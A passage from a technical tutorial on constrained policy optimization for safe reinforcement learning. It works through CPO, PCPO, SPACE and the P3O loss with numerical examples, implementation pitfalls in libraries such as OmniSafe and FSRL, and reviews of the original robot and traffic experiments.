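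The trust region is an ellipsoid around the current policy, and the cost limit is a flat boundary that may cut through it. The best step leads to the point furthest in the direction of $g$ that is inside the ellipsoid and on the permitted side of the boundary.

### The dual problem and the closed-form step

The program has as many unknowns as the policy has parameters. Its dual has one unknown per constraint. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier for the trust region and $\nu$ the multiplier for the cost limit. In this section, $\nu$ therefore plays the part that $\lambda$ played in the Lagrangian methods. With

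$$q = g^T H^{-1} g, \qquad r = g^T H^{-1} b, \qquad s = b^T H^{-1} b,$$

the dual problem is

$$\min_{\lambda>0,\ \nu\ge0}\ \frac{q - 2\nu r + \nu^2 s}{2\lambda} + \lambda\delta - \nu c,$$

and its solution gives the step

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\lambda^*}\,H^{-1}\big(g - \nu^* b\big).$$

The step is a TRPO step on the gradient of reward minus $\nu^*$ times cost. A positive $r$ means that raising the reward also raises the cost, which is usual near the limit.

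With one cost limit, the solution needs no iteration, and there are three possibilities:

- **The plain TRPO step is within the limit.** Then $\nu^* = 0$, $\lambda^* = \sqrt{q/(2\delta)}$ and CPO takes the TRPO step.
- **The TRPO step breaks the limit, but some policy in the trust region meets it.** Then both constraints bind, and
$$\lambda^* = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - c^2/s}}, \qquad \nu^* = \frac{r + \lambda^* c}{s}.$$
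- **No policy in the trust region meets the limit.** This happens when $c > 0$ and $c^2/s > 2\delta$. CPO then takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost.

Substituting the multipliers of the second case into the step shows what it does:

$$x^* = -\frac{c}{s}\,H^{-1}b + \frac{1}{\lambda^*}\Big(H^{-1}g - \frac{r}{s}\,H^{-1}b\Big).$$

The first term moves the policy exactly to the cost limit, and the second uses the rest of the KL allowance to increase reward without changing the predicted cost.

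Achiam and colleagues define the trust region as $\tfrac12 x^T H x \le \delta$ in their program, but their closed-form theorem assumes $x^T H x \le \delta$, so the theorem's formulas need $2\delta$ in place of $\delta$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan and colleagues, 2020) has the term $\lambda\delta$ in its dual, which is consistent with the program's definition.

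Because CPO calculates $\nu$ from scratch at every update, it avoids the lag of Lagrangian methods. In the first section's toy model, it would use the right multiplier, 1, from the first update. But it also carries nothing over between updates to smooth out noise, so an error in the estimated cost directly affects the step.

Later methods reuse the same program with a different cost constraint. For example, *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constrains a quantile of the cost, so $b$ becomes the gradient of that constraint.

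### A two-parameter example

Let $H$ be the identity matrix, $g = (1,1)$, $b = (1,0)$, $\delta = 0.02$ and $c = -0.05$. Both parameters raise the reward equally, only the first raises the cost, and the slack is 0.05. Then $q = 2$, $r = 1$ and $s = 1$.

The TRPO step is $\sqrt{2\delta/q}\;g = (0.141, 0.141)$. It raises the predicted cost by 0.141, nearly three times the slack. For CPO,

$$\lambda^* = \sqrt{\frac{2-1}{0.04-0.0025}} = 5.16, \qquad \nu^* = 1 - 5.16\times0.05 = 0.742,$$

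and the step is $\big((1-0.742)/5.16,\ 1/5.16\big) = (0.05, 0.194)$. It uses exactly the available slack, and its KL divergence is $\tfrac12(0.05^2+0.194^2) = 0.02$, the full allowance. The predicted reward gain is 0.244, against 0.283 for the TRPO step. Shortening the TRPO step until it met the limit would give (0.05, 0.05) and a gain of only 0.10. CPO does better because it changes the direction of the step as well as its length.

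The next table changes only the slack.

| Slack ($-c$) | $\nu^*$ | Step | Predicted reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | (0.141, 0.141) | 0.283 |
| 0.05 | 0.74 | (0.05, 0.194) | 0.244 |
| 0 | 1.00 | (0, 0.2) | 0.200 |
| −0.10 | 1.58 | (−0.1, 0.173) | 0.073 |
| −0.15 | 2.13 | (−0.15, 0.132) | −0.018 |
| below −0.20 | none | recovery step | – |

A policy slightly over its cost limit can get back under it and still gain reward in the same update. At a slack of −0.15, getting back under the limit uses so much of the KL allowance that the predicted reward falls.

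### Conjugate gradients instead of a matrix inverse

In the example, $H^{-1}$ is trivial to compute. The largest policy that Achiam and colleagues trained, for a simulated humanoid, has about 9,000 parameters, so its Fisher matrix has about 81 million entries. With a million parameters, the matrix would have $10^{12}$ entries and take up 4 terabytes in single precision.

The conjugate gradient method finds $y = H^{-1}g$ by solving $Hy = g$. Software can compute the matrix-vector products that it needs without forming $H$: it takes the gradient of the KL divergence, multiplies it by the vector and differentiates the resulting number again. The method starts from $y = 0$ and repeats the following steps:

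1. Multiply $H$ by the current search direction, which at the start is $g$.
2. Move $y$ along that direction by the amount that reduces the error most.
3. Compute the remaining error, $g - Hy$.
4. Combine this error with the old direction to get a new one that does not undo earlier progress.

In exact arithmetic, the method needs at most as many rounds as there are parameters. Implementations stop much earlier. By default, FSRL, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, stops after 10 rounds, and SB3-Contrib's implementation of TRPO stops after 15.

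Stopping conjugate gradient early causes errors. If $H$ has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and $g = (1,1)$, the exact $H^{-1}g$ is (1, 0.01). One round gives about (0.02, 0.02), which is a poor direction, and the second round gives the exact answer. CPO also uses $r$, which equals both $g^T(H^{-1}b)$ and $b^T(H^{-1}g)$, but with $b = (1,0)$, one round gives 1 for the first product and about 0.02 for the second. The computed step can then miss the limit even if the linear model of the cost is perfect. Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, name errors from too few rounds as one of two main problems for CPO and similar methods.

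Conjugate gradients save memory, but the update still takes a lot of computation. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that in TRPO each round needs a matrix-vector product, the line search adds policy evaluations, and the total computation grows with the size of the policy, the number of rounds and the batch size. CPO needs two solves where TRPO needs one, which makes up to 22 products per update in FSRL. OmniSafe (2023), another open-source library, can reduce the work by computing the products on only a fraction of the states. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that CPO is hard to scale to larger models and harder tasks because it depends on the TRPO update.

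Lim and Yoo avoid conjugate gradients by approximating the Fisher matrix one layer at a time. For a layer with 64 inputs and 32 outputs, the matrix has 4.2 million entries. They replace it with the Kronecker product of a 64 × 64 and a 32 × 32 matrix, which together have 5,120 entries and are easy to invert. Their method earned 10.3% to 50.2% more reward than the best baseline that respected the cost limit. However, it also replaces CPO's dual problem with a weighted blend of the two gradients and uses a stricter KL limit, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the new approximation.

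### Checking the step

The step solves an approximate problem, so it may break the real constraints. For example, suppose the policy cuts across with probability 0.01 and $\delta = 0.02$. Under the quadratic model of the KL divergence, the log-odds of cutting across can rise by 2.0, which raises the probability to 7%. The actual KL divergence is then 0.043, more than twice the limit. The quadratic model is accurate for probabilities near 50% but poor for rare actions.

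A backtracking line search corrects this by evaluating the full step on the batch and, if the step fails, multiplying it by 0.8 and trying again. In this example, the second candidate has a divergence of 0.023 and also fails. The third has a divergence of 0.013 and passes, so the probability becomes 3.5%.

CPO's test has three conditions:

- The measured KL divergence is at most $\delta$.
- The cost surrogate has risen by no more than the slack or, if the policy is already over the limit, has not risen at all.
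- The reward surrogate has not fallen. OmniSafe and FSRL apply this condition only if the policy was within its limit before the update.

The exception in the last condition is necessary because, in the table row with a slack of −0.15, the predicted reward falls at any step length. Without the exception, the search would reject every candidate and leave the policy over its limit. The cost condition is weaker than the program, which requires a policy over the limit to come back under it in one update. The test accepts any step that does not raise the cost, so after some backtracking, getting back under the limit may take several updates.

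If every candidate fails, OmniSafe keeps the old policy. Because the line search uses the same batch and critics as the step itself, it detects errors in the linear and quadratic approximations but not in the estimated costs.

### Several cost limits

With $m$ cost limits, the problem has $m$ cost gradients $b_1,\ldots,b_m$ and $m$ multipliers $\nu_1,\ldots,\nu_m$. In the dual, $r$ becomes a vector of length $m$, and $s$ becomes an $m \times m$ matrix $S$ with entries $b_i^T H^{-1} b_j$. The off-diagonal entries measure how a step that lowers one cost affects another.

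With $m$ limits, the dual still has only $m+1$ unknowns, but each limit requires another critic and another conjugate gradient solve. Ten limits need 11 solves instead of the two needed for one limit. The simple closed form also no longer applies, because any subset of the limits may bind, and ten limits have 1,024 subsets. A numerical solver finds the multipliers instead, which is quick for a handful of limits.

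The approach does not scale to a separate limit for every time step. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* that the computation then grows nearly with the cube of the episode length, so doubling the length would take about eight times the work. They instead limit the largest cost in an episode, which requires only one limit per cost function.

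### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks, Circle and Gather, with simulated robots. They used a point mass with two controls and a four-legged ant with eight on both tasks, and a humanoid with ten only on Circle. Circle is the running task from the first section, with a cost of 1 for each step outside the safe zone, a narrow band through the circle's centre. For the ant, the circle has a radius of 10 and the band extends 3 to either side of the centre. In Gather, the robot earns 10 for each apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

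| Task | Cost limit | Seeds | Steps per batch | Episodes per batch, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 5 | 50,000 | 770 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 10 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 10 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 5 | 50,000 | 3,300 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 10 | 100,000 | 200 |

A seed is one repetition of training with different random numbers. The last column divides the batch by the longest possible episode.

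The first comparison was with TRPO, which ignores the cost. TRPO's policies exceeded the cost limits, so the limits restricted what the robots could do.

The second comparison was with a primal-dual baseline, a Lagrangian method. It used the same trust region and line search as CPO, and the better of two step sizes for the multiplier. Its policies usually met the limit in the end, but the cost often overshot the limit or fell well below it during training. CPO kept the cost near the limit in all five tasks, generally without losing reward. The two point-mass tasks, where it kept the cost closest to the limit, also had by far the most episodes per batch. More episodes make the estimate of $c$ less noisy, which may explain part of the difference.

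In the third comparison, TRPO trained on the reward with a fixed penalty weight of 1, 5 or 50 on the cost. The results depended heavily on the weight, as the first section described for the ant, whereas CPO reached a useful trade-off without a search for the right weight.

These results support CPO's main claim, but they cover few tasks, and the baseline was the simplest kind of Lagrangian method, without the damping that Stooke and colleagues later added to the multiplier. In four of the five tasks, the reported cost is the slightly inflated version that CPO constrained for extra safety. Later benchmarks were less favourable to CPO, and Lim and Yoo write that their findings contradict the 2017 results.

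### Choices for an implementer, and signs of trouble

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes CPO as more complex to implement than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives the main settings and what tends to happen when they are wrong.

| Setting | Common value | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL limit $\delta$ | 0.01 | The first candidate always passes, but reward hardly improves | The line search shortens most steps, and the cost of the next batch is often above the prediction |
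| Conjugate gradient rounds | 10–15 | The full step misses the limit even in the linear model | Updates take longer with no gain |
| Damping | 0.1 | Very large steps, invalid numbers, many rejected candidates | The measured KL divergence of the full step is far below $\delta$ |
| Line-search tries | 10–20, each 0.8 times the last | Many updates leave the policy unchanged | Updates accept tiny steps and training stalls |

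Lim and Yoo report that most work uses a $\delta$ between 0.01 and 0.02. They use 0.005 to 0.01, accepting slower learning for steadier updates.

Damping adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $H$, because a batch may contain almost no information about some directions in parameter space. If the curvature in one direction is 0.001 and the gradient is 1, the undamped step is proportional to 1,000, while a damping of 0.1 reduces this to 9.9. Damping also makes the algorithm overestimate the KL divergence. With the same damping, a step in a direction where the true curvature is 0.01 uses only about 9% of the KL limit when it appears to use all of it.

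Generalized advantage estimation has a smoothing parameter between 0 and 1, which needs to be set separately for cost. Achiam and colleagues used 0.95 for reward. For cost, a value of 1 made the estimated cost gradient much too large for the ant and the humanoid, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. A value of 0.5 worked best, and 0.92 worked nearly as well.

Some problems come from the code rather than a setting, and the first is a mismatch of units. In CPO's optimization problem, $b$ is the gradient of a total cost, including the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. OmniSafe and FSRL measure $c$ as a total per episode but compute $b$ from the average cost advantage per step, without that factor. If the cost is 24 and the limit is 25, their line searches let the average cost advantage rise by 1 per step, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is a predicted rise of 100 in the discounted cost.

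The mismatch also means the limit rarely affects the step. The largest change in predicted cost within the trust region is $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, and $s$ can't exceed the average squared cost advantage, apart from sampling error. FSRL by default scales the advantages so that this average is 1. At $\delta = 0.01$, the largest change is then about 0.14, so the limit affects the computed step only when the episode cost is within about 0.14 of the limit, 25. Otherwise the algorithm takes either a plain TRPO step or a step that only lowers the cost. An implementer can detect this by logging which case of the closed form each update used, and can fix it by expressing $b$ and $c$ in the same units.

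The second problem is a sign error in the CPO code in OmniSafe's documentation. Achiam and colleagues derived the closed form $\nu^* = (\lambda^* c - r)/s$ for minimising $g^T x$. For maximising, $g$ and $r$ both change sign. The code takes $g$ as the gradient to maximise but uses the formula for minimising. In the two-parameter example, it therefore gets $\nu = 0$ and computes the TRPO step (0.141, 0.141). The line search backtracks five times, to (0.046, 0.046), for a predicted gain of 0.093 instead of 0.244. If the policy is over the limit by 0.05, the code again computes the TRPO step, which raises the cost at any length, so the line search rejects every candidate. Benchmark results from this code may therefore understate what CPO can do.

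FSRL has the right sign but rescales the step to length 1 before the line search, which discards the length determined by the dual problem. In the example, only the ninth of its ten candidates passes. If all ten fail, the code keeps the last rejected candidate as the new policy.

The two-parameter example is a quick test for such errors. A correct implementation returns (0.05, 0.194) before the line search. If it returns (0.05, 0.132), it has used $\delta$ where the formula needs $2\delta$.

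## Stepping for reward, then projecting back to the limit (PCPO)

CPO looks for the best step that satisfies the trust region and the cost limit at the same time. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split this problem in two. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes a plain TRPO step, which raises reward and ignores cost. It then projects the result, which means that it replaces the intermediate policy by the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. If the TRPO step already meets the limit, the projection changes nothing.

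### The update formula

In the notation of the previous section, $g$ and $b$ are the reward and cost gradients, $c$ is the excess cost, $H$ is the Fisher matrix and $q = g^TH^{-1}g$. The reward step is

$$x_{1/2} = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q}}\;H^{-1}g.$$

The projection solves

$$\min_x\ \tfrac12\,(x-x_{1/2})^T L\,(x-x_{1/2}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^Tx \le 0,$$

where the matrix $L$ defines "nearest". With $L = I$, the identity matrix, the projection minimises the Euclidean distance between the two sets of parameters. With $L = H$, it minimises the KL divergence between the two policies, to second order. The solution in both cases is

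$$x = x_{1/2} - \max\left(0,\ \frac{b^Tx_{1/2}+c}{b^TL^{-1}b}\right)L^{-1}b.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the reward step would exceed the limit. The denominator is how much one unit of movement along $-L^{-1}b$ reduces the cost, so the fraction is the distance to move.

PCPO needs neither a multiplier for the limit nor a line search. The KL version needs two conjugate gradient solves, for $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$, while the Euclidean version needs only the first. The projection also has a solution when no policy in the trust region meets the limit, whereas CPO must switch to a recovery step in that case.

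### Why the result falls short of the CPO step

In the earlier two-parameter example, $H$ is the identity, $g = (1,1)$, $b = (1,0)$, $\delta = 0.02$ and $c = -0.05$. The reward step is (0.141, 0.141), which exceeds the limit by $0.141 - 0.05 = 0.091$. The projection subtracts 0.091 from the first parameter and returns (0.05, 0.141). Its predicted reward gain is 0.191, compared with 0.244 for the CPO step, (0.05, 0.194). Both projections give the same result because $H$ is the identity.

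The table varies the slack.

| Slack ($-c$) | PCPO step | PCPO gain | CPO gain | Share of the KL allowance that PCPO uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | (0.141, 0.141) | 0.283 | 0.283 | 100% |
| 0.10 | (0.10, 0.141) | 0.241 | 0.273 | 75% |
| 0.05 | (0.05, 0.141) | 0.191 | 0.244 | 56% |
| 0 | (0, 0.141) | 0.141 | 0.200 | 50% |

The reward step uses the whole KL allowance, half of it on changing the first parameter. When the projection undoes most of that change, it frees part of the allowance, but PCPO has no further step to use it.

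The same point is visible in the algebra. With $r$ and $s$ as in the CPO solution, the KL version of the PCPO step is

$$x = -\frac{c}{s}H^{-1}b + \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q}}\left(H^{-1}g - \frac{r}{s}H^{-1}b\right)$$

whenever the limit binds. The CPO step has the same two terms and differs only in the factor in front of the second, which is $1/\lambda^*$ instead of $\sqrt{2\delta/q}$. In the example these factors are 0.194 and 0.141. An implementer who lengthened the second term until it used up the KL allowance would therefore recover the CPO step.

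The loss grows as the reward and cost directions align. At zero slack, PCPO gains a fraction $\sqrt{1 - r^2/(qs)}$ of what CPO gains, where $r/\sqrt{qs}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At 45 degrees, as in the example, the fraction is 0.71. If the cosine is 0.95, because nearly everything that earns reward also incurs cost, the fraction falls to 0.31. Near the limit, PCPO can make up the difference only with more updates, each of which needs fresh data.

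### Two meanings of "nearest"

The projections differ when parameters have unequal effects on the action probabilities. Let $H$ have 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, so the second parameter has a much weaker effect, and let $g = (3,1)$, $b = (1,1)$, $\delta = 0.02$ and $c = 0$.

| Step | Parameter change | Predicted reward change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward step alone | (0.138, 0.459) | +0.872 | 0.020 |
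| Then KL projection | (0.083, −0.083) | +0.167 | 0.004 |
| Then Euclidean projection | (−0.161, 0.161) | −0.321 | 0.014 |
| CPO | (0.191, −0.191) | +0.381 | 0.020 |

The TRPO step moves the second parameter a long way because moving it uses little of the KL allowance. For the same reason, the KL projection reduces the cost mostly by changing that parameter. The Euclidean projection subtracts 0.298 from each parameter, which reverses the useful change in the first, and the resulting update lowers the reward.

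The Euclidean projection can also leave the trust region. If the diagonal of $H$ is 1 and 10, $g = (1,0)$, and the other values stay the same, the reward step is (0.2, 0) and the Euclidean projection gives (0.1, −0.1). The KL divergence of this step is 0.055, nearly three times $\delta$, so its predicted cost is less reliable than the formula implies. The KL projection stays in the trust region if the current policy is within the limit, because projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point in the set.

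### Bounds on a single update

That property lets Yang and colleagues reuse the CPO bounds for the KL version. If the starting policy is feasible, the worst-case reward loss and constraint violation are the same as for CPO. If it is over the limit, $\delta + c^2/(2s)$ replaces $\delta$ in both bounds, because the projection may have to move the policy outside the trust region. The Euclidean version has no such bound.

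The paper describes the worst-case violation as tolerable when $\delta$ is small. Its experiments use $\delta = 10^{-4}$, a hundredth of the common value, and $\gamma = 0.995$ for the robots. If $\epsilon_C = 1$ and each step's cost is at most 1, the bound permits a violation of about 560, even though no policy's discounted cost can exceed 200.

### Where each version stops

The convergence result concerns the points at which the update becomes zero. It assumes that the reward has bounded curvature, with constant $\ell$, and that the policies within the limit form a closed convex set in parameter space, which is rarely true of a neural network. On the boundary, the two versions stop where

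$$\text{KL: } g = \alpha b, \qquad\qquad \text{Euclidean: } H^{-1}g = \alpha b,$$

for some $\alpha \ge 0$. (The paper minimises negative reward, so its $g$ has the opposite sign.)

The KL condition is the usual first-order condition for a constrained optimum, under which every small change that raises the reward also raises the cost. The Euclidean condition is the same only if $Hb$ points in the direction of $b$. With $H$ as in the table and $b = (1,1)$, the Euclidean update is zero when $g$ is proportional to $(1, 0.1)$, even though raising the first parameter and lowering the second by the same amount would increase the reward without raising the cost.

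In theory, then, the KL version stops at the right kind of point, but such a point is not always a good one. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the task is to maximise $5x_1^2 - x_2^2$ subject to $x_1 + x_2 \le -1$, where the objective can grow without limit. Starting from (0.5, −2), the KL version stops on the boundary, while the Euclidean version continues to ever higher values. The paper describes the stopping point as a local optimum. However, the only boundary point with $g = \alpha b$ is (0.25, −1.25), which satisfies the first-order condition but is the lowest point along the boundary, not a maximum. Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from this example.

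The theorem also gives a condition for each update to improve the reward. For the KL version, the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ must exceed $\ell\eta/2$, where $\eta = \sqrt{2\delta/q}$ is the length factor of the reward step. A smaller $\delta$ makes this easier to satisfy by reducing $\eta$, and damping does so by raising every eigenvalue of $H$.

For the Euclidean version, the stated conditions are that no eigenvalue of $H$ exceeds 1 and that $\eta < 2/\ell$, but these are not sufficient. If the reward is linear, $\ell$ can be as small as we like, so the table's example meets both conditions, yet the Euclidean update lowers the reward. The proof replaces $g^TH^{-1}x$ with $g^Tx$ in an inequality, which a limit on the eigenvalues does not justify. The paper then derives a maximum condition number for $H$ (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue), but that derivation also confuses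 the largest eigenvalue of $H^{-1}$ with the smallest eigenvalue of $H$, so the bound is not a reliable test for implementers.

### Conditioning in practice

In practice, a high condition number also means that conjugate gradients need more rounds to compute $H^{-1}b$ accurately. In one of the traffic tasks described below, the KL version broke the limit even more than plain TRPO did. Yang and colleagues traced this to an ill-conditioned Fisher matrix. When they increased the number of conjugate gradient rounds from 10 to 20, the error in the direction shrank and the policy kept to the limit better. The Euclidean version avoids the problem because it uses $b$ directly.

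This leaves a real trade-off. The KL projection is better when the Fisher matrix is accurate, and the Euclidean one may keep the cost lower when the matrix is poorly estimated. Three quantities, logged for each update, help to tell which case applies:

- **The predicted cost after projection, $c + b^Tx$.** It should never be above zero. Even an inaccurate estimate $v$ of $H^{-1}b$ satisfies this, provided that the code uses $b^Tv$ in the denominator and $b^Tv$ is positive. A positive value therefore points to a coding error.
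- **The KL divergence of the step.** From a feasible policy, the KL version should stay near or below $\delta$. A much larger value suggests too few conjugate gradient rounds.
- **The predicted reward change, $g^Tx$.** If it is often negative for the Euclidean version while the policy is feasible, the projection is undoing the reward step, and the KL version is worth trying.

The PCPO paper has the same mismatch of units as CPO code. Its printed projection problem omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, although the proof of the bound includes it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the projection leaves out nearly all of the predicted rise in cost while the policy is feasible, and moves about 100 times too far once the policy breaks the limit. CPO's trust region would stop such a step, but PCPO's projection has no trust region.

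### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues used the Circle and Gather tasks from the CPO paper, with point-mass and ant agents and the same cost limits. They added two traffic tasks, both with a cost limit of 0. In Grid, the agent controls the traffic lights of a road network and earns reward for throughput, but no light should stay red for more than 7 consecutive seconds. In Bottleneck, it controls a group of autonomous vehicles where lanes merge, and human-driven cars should not move slowly for more than 10 seconds.

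The baselines were CPO, TRPO, a Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty weight, although the paper shows the last two only for the point mass. Every algorithm used $\delta = 10^{-4}$, and each result averages five runs.

Only PCPO learned policies that met the limit in all the tasks. On average it had 3.5 times less constraint violation than existing methods and about 15% more reward. At equal reward, it had 66 times less violation than CPO in Point-Circle and 15 times less in Point-Gather. The advantage was smaller in the traffic tasks, with 85% less violation in Grid and 5.4 times less in Bottleneck. PCPO also outperformed CPO when each update had only 500 steps of data, 1% of the usual batch for the point mass, though both reward and cost fluctuated more.

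The comparison between the projections largely matches the analysis above. Reward rose more steadily with the KL projection. The Euclidean projection had less total violation except in the two point-mass tasks, whose policies are the simplest. On harder versions of the tasks, with a limit of 0 and a smaller safe area, only the KL projection met the limit at the highest reward, and the Euclidean projection settled on a poor policy in Point-Gather.

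The small $\delta$ probably favours PCPO over CPO. CPO's recovery step cannot leave the trust region, so a $\delta$ 100 times smaller makes that step 10 times shorter, while PCPO's projection has no such limit. The results therefore show that PCPO corrects violations quickly, but they are weaker evidence of its reward at ordinary settings.

A newer comparison suggests that PCPO earns less reward than CPO. Belouadah and colleagues ran both on Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. On the Ant task, where the robot has to run without going too fast, PCPO earned a reward of 1,729 at a cost of 18.5, and CPO earned 3,056 at a cost of 19.6. On Humanoid, PCPO earned 4,706 and CPO 6,213, both under the limit. On PointGoal, PCPO earned 19.8 and CPO 22.6, both slightly over it. The unused KL allowance is a likely cause. But the experiments used the OmniSafe library, whose CPO update mixes units,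 so the code may account for part of the gap.

### Projecting towards a baseline policy

A designer often has an existing controller or recordings of a human driver. The same four researchers extended PCPO to use such a baseline policy, even if it breaks the cost limit. In Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, the resulting algorithm, SPACE, has three steps per update:

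1. Take a TRPO step for reward.
2. Project onto the policies whose discounted divergence from the baseline is at most $h_D$.
3. Project onto the policies that meet the cost limit.

The allowance $h_D$ starts small and grows by an amount proportional to $(J_C(\pi_k)-d)^2$ whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous policy. The baseline therefore guides early learning and loses influence when cost or reward gets worse.

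The paper's combined formula computes both corrections from the reward step, so the cost correction doesn't account for the baseline projection. Implementations that use the formula can therefore exceed the cost limit. Suppose that the reward step is (0.141, 0.141), the cost limit is the one in the first example, and the baseline projection moves the policy by (0.05, −0.05). The formula gives (0.10, 0.091), which raises the predicted cost by 0.10 when the limit allows only 0.05. Recomputing the excess cost after the baseline projection gives (0.05, 0.091), which meets the limit.

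SPACE reaches an approximate stationary point, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, in a number of updates that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for either projection, under assumptions similar to PCPO's. Over five tasks, it earned 40% more reward on average than the competing methods, with 10 times fewer violations. Those methods included PCPO and CPO with an added reward for imitating the baseline policy. In one task, a car race with a limit of five uses of the brakes, the baseline policy came from a human player who scored poorly. SPACE improved on that player, while the methods with a constant imitation reward stayed too close to the poor driving. In the circle task, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward with the adjustable allowance as with a fixed $h_D$.

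### Several limits and recent uses of the scheme

With several cost limits, PCPO projects onto each in turn, but a later projection can undo an earlier one. If we add a second limit, $x_2 - x_1 \le 0.05$, to the first example, projecting onto the original limit and then the new one gives (0.071, 0.121), which breaks the original limit of 0.05 on $x_1$. The reverse order gives (0.05, 0.141), which breaks the new limit. Repeating the cycle brings the step closer to meeting both limits but takes more computation.

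Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, add that repeated projections shrink the useful part of the reward step as the number of limits grows. Their method solves for all limits together, in a small set of coordinates that does not depend on the order of the limits. When feasible regions were narrow or limits were strongly coupled, it met every limit but lost about 21% of the return.

Another way to avoid the order problem is a single correction for all limits. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, do this for robot hands, with one limit on the total cost of an episode and another on the largest cost of any single step. A PPO update raises the reward, and a further round of gradient steps then minimises

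$$\omega_C L_C(\theta) + \omega_D L_D(\theta) + \kappa\,\bar D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{k+1/2}),$$

where $L_C$ and $L_D$ are the surrogates for the two costs and $\pi_{k+1/2}$ is the policy after the PPO update. This is cheaper than an exact projection because it needs no Fisher matrix. But the weights $\omega_C$ and $\omega_D$ rise and fall with the measured excess cost, much like Lagrange multipliers, so the update no longer lands on the predicted limit and can lag behind a violation.

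On five simulated hand tasks, with three runs each, MDPO generally kept the episode cost below or close to its limit of 35. Some competing methods met that limit but still had many unsafe steps. The comparison included no exact projection method, so it does not show how much performance is lost by using MDPO's correction, which takes less computation.

Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, return to the Euclidean projection but replace the linear cost model with a more cautious one. The network's output is added to that of a safe backup controller and starts at zero, so the first policy is safe. After each gradient step, the algorithm uses recent trial runs to estimate how the safety measures respond to parameter changes, adds a margin for curvature, and projects onto the region it estimates to be safe. It then tests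 the new policy and enlarges the margin if the test fails. Every policy it keeps has passed the test, but the algorithm also runs the unprojected update to measure its safety, which could cause an accident on real hardware. Cao and colleagues have tried the method only on a regression problem and a simple control system.

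## Clipped objectives with an exact penalty or a switch (P3O and CRPO)

The two methods in this section are the simplest to code. Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O) adds one penalty term to the PPO loss. Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) keeps the loss unchanged and chooses before each update whether to raise the reward or lower the cost. Neither method learns a Lagrange multiplier or needs a feasible starting policy.

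### The P3O loss

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, minimise

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\min\big(r\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A\big)\big] + \kappa\,\max\big(0,\ \mathcal L_C(\theta)\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_C(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb E}\big[\max\big(r\hat A_C,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_C\big)\big] + (1-\gamma)\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big),$$

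where $r$ is again the ratio of new to old action probability. The terms are:

- **The reward term** is the clipped PPO objective with its sign reversed.
- **The cost expectation** predicts how much the new policy changes the cost per step.
- **The term $(1-\gamma)(J_C(\pi_k)-d)$** is the current excess cost, converted to the same per-step units. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an excess of 1 counts as 0.01.
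- **The outer maximum**, often called a hinge or ReLU, removes the charge when the predicted cost is within the limit. The loss is then the ordinary PPO loss.
- **The penalty weight $\kappa$** sets the charge per unit of predicted violation.

Each additional cost limit adds a critic and a hinge term to the method, and there is no dual problem to solve. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with cost limits of 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. When the loss included only one of the hinge terms, the agent exceeded the other limit, but with both terms it met both limits by the end of training.

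### Why the cost is clipped the other way

PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms to avoid overestimating a gain in reward. For cost, P3O takes the maximum to avoid underestimating a rise. The table uses $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the cost advantages from the hazard example, +2 for cutting across and −1 for driving round.

| Cost advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Maximum (P3O) | Minimum |
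|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

In the first two rows, the new policy is more dangerous than the old one, and the maximum includes the whole change. In the last two rows, the new policy is safer, and the maximum stops decreasing once the probability has changed by 20%.

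With a minimum in the cost term, the first row would be flat at 2.4, so no gradient would bring the probability of cutting across back down. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) prints its cost term with a minimum, and anyone who copies that formula into code will get this fault.

### The exact-penalty theorem

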